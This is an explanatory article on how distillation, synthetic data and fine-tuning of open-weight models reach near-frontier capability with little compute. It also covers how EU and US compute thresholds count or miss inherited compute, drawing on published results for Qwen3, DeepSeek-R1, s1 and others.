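# Distillation, synthetic data and fine-tuned derivatives: how small training runs reach near-frontier capability, and how rules count them

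## What training compute measures and why rules count it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an AI model. The European Union and the United States have both used it to decide which models need official oversight, and several proposed international treaties would do the same. They use it because models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. But a developer who starts from a model that somebody else has trained, or who trains a new model on text that a stronger one generated, may reach high capability with little computing of their own. Whether the rules cover such a model depends on which computation they count.

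### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model is a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters in very small steps so that those probabilities fit the training data better.

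Pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text, has traditionally used most of the computing. The resulting model can serve as a base model for further training. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use the term post-training for all training after pre-training.

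Some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run such an open-weight model and train it further, and the altered model is a derivative of the original. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). This may be possible even when the teacher's parameters are private, if its outputs are available. Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use as training material.

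The Chinese company Alibaba combined synthetic data, fine-tuning and distillation to train Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team pre-trained every model, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, on the same 36 trillion tokens. Trillions of those tokens were synthetic, generated by earlier Qwen models. The team then used fine-tuning on long worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. It trained the smaller models on the outputs of the larger ones, and reports that this gave better performance than reinforcement learning and was more efficient. It published all the weights under a licence that lets others modify them.

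### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. A total in FLOP is easily confused with a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

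Nobody has to meter the chips to get a fair estimate for a language model. A short formula does it:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from Kaplan and colleagues. For every token of training text, the model makes a prediction in a forward pass, which multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum. That takes two operations per parameter. A backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more. The formula leaves out some operations whose number grows with the length of the text the model takes in at once, but these were a small part of the total for the models they studied. Researchers also differ over which parameters to count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan's group left out the tables that turn tokens into numbers, whereas later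 work included them.

Qwen3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, but its mixture-of-experts design uses only 22 billion of them on any given token. Using 22 billion in the formula gives about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures are estimates for pre-training alone.

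### From operations to capability

Training compute matters because of scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and comparing them. Kaplan and colleagues studied loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). When they chose the model size well for each compute budget, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Because this relation held over eight orders of magnitude, people can use a compute budget to roughly estimate performance.

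A model's capability also depends a good deal on how the developer divides compute between parameters and training tokens. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the two should grow in equal proportion. Most developers had been building ever larger models but training each on about 300 billion tokens. To test the idea, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tasks, a difference that their FLOP counts would not have shown.

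Developers now deliberately train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla recipe of roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they overtrain these models because small models are cheap to run afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B received about 21,000 tokens per parameter, using 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of some 55 billion parameters. A small model's compute count can therefore be high for what the model can do. Distillation and fine-tuning cause the opposite error, which is the one that worries regulators, because the count then understates the model's capability.

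### Why rule-makers chose this number

Under EU rules, a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, ordinarily counts as "general-purpose" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, and the law presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25. American rules have used a threshold of 10^26. That figure goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of treaty proposals, lists four that would prohibit training beyond a set amount, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

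Legislators could cite scaling laws as a reason to count training compute. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act and available on the AI Act Service Desk, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and foresees adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But capability tests presumably track capability more closely, so scaling laws can't fully explain why rules count compute, and the other reasons are practical.

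One advantage of counting training compute is that developers know the figure before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. The formula uses only the planned model's size and the amount of data, which developers settle before starting a run that costs millions of dollars. The EU's procedure relies on this. Under *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a provider should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished.

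Outsiders can also check the figure. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains how to estimate compute from either the architecture and the amount of data or the chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI applies such methods to models whose developers disclose little. Heim and Koessler add that a company that rents out chips could confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or model design.

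A high threshold spares universities and small firms the burden of regulation because runs that reach it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. Those figures assume a rental price they call optimistic and exclude staff and experiments. The threshold will not spare them indefinitely, because computing is getting cheaper and training runs are using more of it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. At that rate, it would grow from the EU's upper threshold to the American one in about a year and a half.

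The European Commission, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, uses training compute to set its lower threshold. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that compute combines model size and quantity of data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" in the same paragraph and reserves the right to change its approach.

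Another advantage Heim and Koessler list is that compute is hard to cheat on. A developer might tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but cannot use less compute and keep the same capability, at least "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". That condition matters because it assumes a developer who trains from scratch by a fixed method. Someone who can download a strong model, or buy its answers by the million, has other ways to use less compute.

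### A first filter, and a loose one

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight, so the one between compute and risk is weaker still. They want the compute threshold to work as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Precautions that turn out to be unnecessary can be dropped. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, which first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and investigate in full only if it does.

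This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models, because the evaluation that follows will clear them. It helps much less with dangerous models below the threshold, because nothing prompts anyone to evaluate them. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave those risks partly to other kinds of regulation.

They also recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 per cent more compute (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they know of), and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be far too burdensome. Yet the same paper cites estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If both figures are right, the small amount of extra compute is a poor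 reason to ignore it, though the argument about burden still holds. The AI Act's preamble, by contrast, includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total.

Critics argue that compute has always been a loose proxy for risk. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), published by Cohere, a Canadian language model developer with a stake in the matter, argues that better data, fine-tuning and distillation raise capability without a matching rise in compute, and that the harm a capable model does depends heavily on where and how people use it. One of its examples is that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This comparison is weaker than it looks because it uses parameter counts rather than training compute, and the smaller model may have been trained on far more text. The models also come from different generations, so part of the gap is due to ordinary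 progress in methods.

Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team made a stronger version of this argument a year later in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. They accept that compute was a reasonable proxy when the EU drafted its AI Act, since pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of the total. Reasoning training, a form of post-training that gets models to work through a problem at length before answering, changed that. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch's best guess is that the training behind this difference used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, but OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and part of the gain comes from letting the model compute for longer when it answers. Epoch still wants to keep the measure because developers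 allocate compute in advance, auditors can check it later, and the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that use the most compute.

### When someone else has paid

That last expectation concerns where new capability first appears, not how much compute other developers need to obtain it afterwards. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to all the compute behind it, assuming that one developer did the training from the beginning. Distillation breaks this assumption because the student's developer runs a modest amount of training, while the compute used to train the teacher is recorded by another company or under an earlier project at the same one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) calls this the "distillation loophole" and finds it in the industry's own measurement guidance, which Heim and Koessler recommend.

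Further training of an open-weight model has the same effect. Suppose a small company downloads the largest Qwen3 model and fine-tunes it on one billion tokens. By the formula, the company's own count is 6 × 22 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a single A100 can perform in a week and about 1/800 of the lowest EU threshold. The resulting model also depends on the roughly 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba used, about 36,000 times as much. Compute used on an earlier model and carried over into a later one is called inherited compute. European and American rules treat it differently, and there is no agreement on whether it should count toward the new model's total.

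## Training a student model on a teacher's probabilities

A developer that runs the teacher on its own hardware can record the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. White-box distillation trains the student to reproduce those probabilities. A developer that sees only the teacher's finished text must use black-box distillation, which passes on much less information per token.

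### From scores to a loss

A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j

T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T spreads them more evenly. Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one answer. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that this may make their outputs less informative to a student. Raising T gives the other answers more probability, so the student can learn from them too.

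Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". The student ranks the two less likely tokens in the wrong order.

| Next token | Teacher's score | Teacher's probability, T = 1 | Teacher's probability, T = 2 | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 4 |
| sofa | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| moon | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 2 |

The training text continues with "mat". Ordinary training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Teacher and student both gave "mat" 0.87, so both have a loss of 0.14, and this measure cannot tell them apart. Distillation adds a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two whole distributions. For each token it multiplies the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's and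 the student's, and it adds up the results. The KL divergence is zero when the distributions match. The full loss is:

loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy with the actual next token + λ × T² × KL(teacher at T, student at T)

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the text. The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the KL term's effect on the parameters by a factor of about T². In the example, the KL divergence at T = 2 is 0.155, or 0.62 after multiplying by T² = 4. With λ at one half, the student's loss is 0.07 + 0.31 = 0.38, and nearly all of it comes from the confusion between "sofa" and "moon". The KL term raises the student's score for "sofa", lowers its score for "moon" and leaves its score for "mat" unchanged.

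The smaller probabilities in the teacher's output indicate which wrong answers are nearly right. A sentence in the training data shows only one continuation. To learn from ordinary text that "sofa" follows about 12 per cent of the time, a student would need many similar sentences, whereas the teacher gives that probability directly.

### A method for making models cheaper to run

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and introduced its temperature setting. The aim was to reduce the computation needed to run models, because averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy but is too slow for a product with many users. Rich Caruana's group had already shown that one small model could learn to imitate a large collection, and Hinton and his colleagues generalised the idea. They also pointed out that soft probabilities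 carry more information per example than single correct answers, so a student can often learn from much less data than its teacher needed.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test of this method on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student at first missed 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because it had learned that "3" was never the answer. After they raised a single number that set its overall tendency to answer "3", it missed only 14. They chose the size of that correction using test results, which makes the figure look slightly better than it should. Even so, the student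 had evidently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

In a speech recognition test from the same paper, ten models together classified 61.1 per cent of sound frames correctly, against 58.9 per cent for one model of the same design. A single student trained on the ten models' averaged probabilities reached 60.8 per cent, so it kept more than 80 per cent of the gain.

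*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) later applied distillation to a language model. It shrank BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words, from 110 million parameters to 66 million. The student kept 97 per cent of BERT's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and ran 60 per cent faster. Its training took about 90 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or 720 GPU-hours, not counting the training of BERT itself. The paper compares this with RoBERTa, a related model that needed a day on 1,024 GPUs, about 34 times as many GPU-hours, though those GPUs had twice the memory.

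Sanh and colleagues also initialized DistilBERT with weights copied from every second layer of its teacher, BERT. When they started from random weights, the GLUE score fell by 3.69 points. Removing the loss on the teacher's probabilities lowered it by 2.96 points. The copied weights therefore mattered at least as much as the copied outputs, and Google had paid for the computation that produced both.

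### When a teacher saves compute

For years it was unclear whether distillation saves compute overall. Several developers reported that distilled students beat ordinary models of the same size, but at least one group found the reverse. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford ran a controlled comparison in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of runs they held the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, and in another they held the student fixed and varied the teacher. They set λ to 1, so that the students learned from the teacher alone, and the temperature to 1, which had given the best students. Softening probably matters less for language than for digits, because the next word is rarely as certain as the identity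 of a digit.

From these runs they fitted a law for the student's loss on real text:

student loss = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the distillation run. The bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or sees more data, just as in ordinary scaling laws, so a very large student with unlimited data ends up where its teacher is. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

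g = (1 / L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁ × f₁)

Here L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The law predicted the measured losses to within about 1 per cent. It has no separate terms for the teacher's size and training data because, in the experiments, they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

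How distillation compares with ordinary training depends on whether the teacher's compute is counted. By the usual formula, training a student with N parameters on D tokens takes 6 × N × D operations. Scoring the same text with a teacher of N_T parameters adds 2 × N_T × D, since the teacher makes only a forward pass. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the compute of the run, not counting the teacher's own training.

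Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training at equal compute. If the teacher's compute isn't counted, distillation gives a better student up to a certain budget, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that budget ordinary training catches up, because a student that learns only from a teacher is limited by the teacher's mistakes. If the developer also has to train the teacher and uses it for only one student, ordinary training gives a better model at every budget. Distillation is worthwhile when a teacher already exists, or when its owner will use it for several students or sell access to it.

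This result matters for compute thresholds, because distillation saves the student's developer no compute once the teacher's training is counted. The evidence is limited, since the study measured loss on web text, not skill at reasoning or coding, and its largest models were small by 2025 standards. But the logic seems sound. If training a teacher and then a student beat direct training with the same total compute, direct training would have been a poor use of that compute.

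### Grading the student's own text

In the experiments above, the teacher scored text from a fixed collection. Researchers call this off-policy distillation, including when the teacher wrote the fixed text itself. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* explains the drawback, which is that the student practises in situations the teacher gets into rather than the ones the student gets into. If a small model makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, it has to continue from there, and a teacher that never makes that mistake gives it no examples of how to do so.

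In on-policy distillation, the student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes the probabilities it would have given to the next token at each position in the answer. Training then raises the student's probability for tokens the teacher rates higher than the student does, and lowers it for tokens the teacher rates lower. In the example of the cat, the student gives "moon" a probability of 0.12 and the teacher gives it 0.02. If the student writes "moon", the feedback at that position is −2, the logarithm of the unrounded ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If it writes "sofa", the feedback is +2. This version minimises the KL divergence with the roles reversed, so the student's probabilities, not the teacher's, determine which tokens count most.

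Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but it typically gives one score for a whole answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a teacher's feedback provides more information as the answer gets longer, while a single reward provides the same small amount at any length.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives the clearest measurement. Alibaba's team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through off-policy distillation and continued training it in two ways, using only mathematics and coding problems.

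| | Starting model | + reinforcement learning | + on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | n/a | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better on every test and used a tenth of the GPU time. If the chips were A100s running at their full rated speed, its 1,800 GPU hours would come to 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 0.1 per cent of what the formula gives for pre-training a model of this size on 36 trillion tokens. The hours do not include training the teacher, which in Qwen3's pipeline had 32 billion or 235 billion parameters.

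Alibaba's team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. When the student had 64 attempts at each problem, distillation raised the share it solved at least once from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each year's test has 30 questions, so each rise amounts to one more question. That is weak evidence for the team's claim, although the average scores are hard to dismiss.

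### Refinements and doubts in 2026

Much of the work in 2026 went into making the teacher's feedback more useful. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, found that in mathematical answers the gap between teacher and student was 3.5 times as large at positions related to style as at positions related to mathematics. Plain on-policy distillation scales its corrections by that gap, so much of the training goes toward matching the teacher's phrasing. Their alternative compares the student with its own base model to identify the preferences it acquired in post-training, and strengthens them only where the teacher's feedback agrees. Across five teacher-student pairs, with students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the average score on six mathematics tests by 7.76 to 10.37 percentage points over the plain method.

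Other groups applied the method earlier in training or to new tasks. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses it in mid-training, between pre-training and post-training. The student continues a passage for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher gives feedback on 16 candidate tokens at each position, which approximates feedback on the full vocabulary. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), which adds on-policy distillation to a publicly described training framework, reports that a student learned shorter reasoning from its teacher with no loss of performance and no reward for correct answers.

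Such runs need little hardware. The LMSYS test ran on one machine with eight GPUs, and in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) each run with Qwen3 models used a single H100. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) used teachers of up to 235 billion parameters and students of up to 30 billion. Its main runs used smaller pairs and lasted 250 steps of 256 examples each. Training agents, which work through long tasks with tools, takes more hardware. *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence* (2026) used 32 H200 GPUs: eight for the teacher, 16 for the student's attempts and eight for updating the student.

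It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Ding and Zhang in which training on only the least probable fifth of the tokens the student had written reproduced the result of training on all of them. Replacing the teacher's feedback on those tokens with one fixed penalty did about as well. In that set-up, the student may have improved only by learning to avoid its own unlikely choices, without gaining any knowledge from the teacher. The survey warns against extending this to other cases, and rightly so, because suppressing unlikely tokens would hardly teach a model facts or methods it lacks.

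*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* helps to explain why results vary. It finds that the method succeeds only when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student did not already meet in training, so a teacher's higher test score is not enough on its own. The method may also work less well on long tasks. A researcher's notes titled *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarise a paper that found the usual token-by-token feedback surprisingly brittle on such tasks.

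### One developer, several sizes

A company that trains its own large model can distil it into smaller ones, and may need almost no extra computation to get the teacher's probabilities. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes how the company trained Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, with the help of Llama 4 Behemoth, which uses 288 billion, a technique Meta calls codistillation. Behemoth's own pre-training already required a forward pass over its data, and Meta reused the resulting probabilities as targets for most of Maverick's data. It ran Behemoth separately only on text that was new in Maverick's training. The loss combined the teacher's probabilities with the actual next tokens, in proportions that changed during training.

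A rough calculation shows how much compute this saved. A forward pass through Behemoth takes about 2 × 288 billion operations per token, and training Maverick on that token takes 6 × 17 billion. Scoring the data only for Maverick would have taken more than five times as much compute as training Maverick. Few developers would use that much, which is why a teacher so much larger than its student makes most sense inside one company's pre-training programme.

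Meta trained Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens. A forum thread, *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, estimates that this took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the formula gives a similar figure. If Maverick was trained on the same amount of text, its own training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, while Behemoth, its teacher, used about five times the threshold. Meta reports "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation but gives no scores for a Maverick trained without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Meta released Maverick, but Behemoth was still in training in April 2025, and according to one engineer's notes, *llama 4*, Meta abandoned it before release because it performed poorly.

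Alibaba distilled its six smaller Qwen3 models during post-training, first off-policy and then on-policy. In preliminary experiments, this took a tenth of the GPU-hours needed to put each small model through the full post-training sequence.

### Students too small, teachers out of reach

Those six models show that the method's results depend on the student's size. On AIME 2024 the 32-billion-parameter teacher scored 81.4. The students scored 79.3 at 14 billion parameters, 76.0 at 8 billion and 73.8 at 4 billion, but only 48.3 at 1.7 billion and 10.7 at 0.6 billion. Some of that decline must come from weaker pre-training, as a smaller model learns less from the same text. Still, the scores mean that a developer cannot transfer a large model's ability to an arbitrarily small one.

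Busbridge and colleagues observed that for a student of fixed size and training, improving the teacher first lowers the student's loss, then stops helping, and eventually raises it. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As the teacher gets better, its probabilities become harder for the student to match (g rises in the law), and past a certain point this mismatch outweighs the teacher's greater accuracy (a lower L_T). The gap depends on the student's ability to learn as well as its size, so more distillation data can narrow it. When Busbridge's group also counted the compute for the teacher's training and scoring, the best teacher for a single student was only slightly larger than the student.

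White-box distillation also requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Matching them token by token assumes that both models divide text into the same tokens, and *OPRD* (2026) defines the problem with a shared vocabulary. Models from one developer's family often meet this condition. That may be one reason so many of the 2026 experiments pair Qwen3 models, which come in many sizes and have public weights. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the case where a company offers its model only through a service that returns text. The student's developer then can't see the teacher's token probabilities, internal states or weights, and has only its written answers to work from.

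## Training a student model on a teacher's written answers

In black-box distillation, the developer chooses prompts, sends them to the teacher, discards some of the answers and fine-tunes a student on the rest. The fine-tuning is routine, so the results depend mostly on what the teacher writes and which answers the developer keeps.

### From prompts to a student

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, more than half of them mathematics problems from websites. They sent each one to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which returned an answer and a reasoning trace, the working it writes before the answer. After dropping failed requests and badly formatted questions, the team had 51,581 left. It then tested two Qwen2.5 models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, on these questions and removed every question that either model solved. From the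 remaining 24,496, the team drew 1,000 by repeatedly picking a subject at random and then a question within it, with better odds for questions with longer traces.

An automated grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the final 1,000 answers to be correct. The team kept the wrong answers because it wanted the student to learn how to work through a problem, which a failed attempt can also show.

The last step uses a standard loss, which *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) gives in this form:

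loss = − sum over all examples of log p(trace and answer, given the prompt)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's whole text, token by token. The loss is the same cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training, applied to text written by the teacher instead of a human, so the student learns nothing about the tokens the teacher nearly chose.

### History: the imitation models of 2023

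Early in 2023 several groups tried to copy ChatGPT by training models on written answers without reasoning traces. The best-known of these models were Alpaca and Vicuna, and Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the technology industry concluded that companies with private models would soon lose their advantage.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that conclusion in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this text. By the usual formula, the largest run took only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

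About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 per cent of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of general knowledge, facts and programming, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Training on more ChatGPT text did not improve the scores, but starting from a larger base model did. In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT and an imitation model each explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. The imitation model's answer is laid out like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its content is entirely wrong, and raters without expertise could easily miss the errors.

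In one experiment that went better, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs written in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and the models' accuracy on that test rose close to ChatGPT's. So few pairs cannot have taught the models much of Wikipedia. The test counts only exact matches, so the pairs probably taught the models to give short answers using facts they had picked up in pre-training. Two years later, the same idea, that fine-tuning brings out what the base model already contains, was used to explain much larger gains.

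The study is a fair account of its time, but it covers weak base models and answers without working. Developers have since changed both.

### Reasoning traces and the students of R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model it had trained to reason, largely by reinforcement learning. It also released six smaller student models, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek made each student by fine-tuning an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family or Meta's Llama 3 family on about 800,000 samples that R1 had generated, going through them two or three times. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students.

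| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
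| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek did not list scores for the students before distillation, but three other teams measured the instruction-tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024 and got 16.5, 16.7 and 26.7. One team averaged 16 attempts at each question, while another took a single attempt with no randomness. Depending on which score is the baseline, distillation added between 46 and 56 points.

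DeepSeek calls it remarkable that its student model with 1.5 billion parameters outperforms the best closed models, which it does in mathematics and on Codeforces, a programming contest site, where it was rated 954 and GPT-4o 759. But it scores 16 points lower than GPT-4o on graduate-level science and about half as much on LiveCodeBench, another programming test.

Training the students took little compute. DeepSeek capped each sample at 32,768 tokens, so three passes over 800,000 samples come to at most 7.9 × 10^10 tokens. Training on that many tokens takes at most 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student and 3.3 × 10^22 for the largest, both below 10^23, the lowest of the EU's thresholds.

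Part of the improvement over 2023 comes from what a trace contains. Besides the final answer, it shows the student how the teacher checks results, notices errors and goes back. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that, in an idealised setting, fine-tuning on traces from a model trained with reinforcement learning gives similar guarantees to reinforcement learning itself, because the traces contain backtracking. In the same setting, the computation needed to answer a problem can grow exponentially without backtracking.

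The student also learns to write much more before it answers. On competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 per cent, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent. Repeated short attempts do not replace longer reasoning. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 GPT-4o attempts at each AIME 2024 question, the score rose only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

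### A thousand examples instead of 800,000

Other groups soon tested how few traces were enough. Four of their experiments started from the same model, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which makes them easier to compare.

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, advertised *Sky-T1* (2025) as a model at the level of OpenAI's o1-preview that cost $450 to train. The team used about 17,000 examples from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model. Muennighoff's group fine-tuned on its 1,000 Gemini traces in 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used only 817 examples. The team searched tens of millions of problems for hard ones, collected solutions from people and from several models including R1, and kept those with clear steps and frequent checking.

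OpenThoughts, by contrast, is a large public collection of reasoning data (Guha, Marten and colleagues, *OpenThoughts*, 2025). One version has 114,000 examples with solutions written by R1. Ye's group fine-tuned the Qwen model on these as a comparison for LIMO, and the OpenThoughts scores below come from that run.

| Training data | Teacher | Examples | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
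|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 samples | R1 | 800,000 | n/a | 72.6 | n/a | 62.1 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | R1 | 114,000 | 16.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 45.5 | 56.8 |
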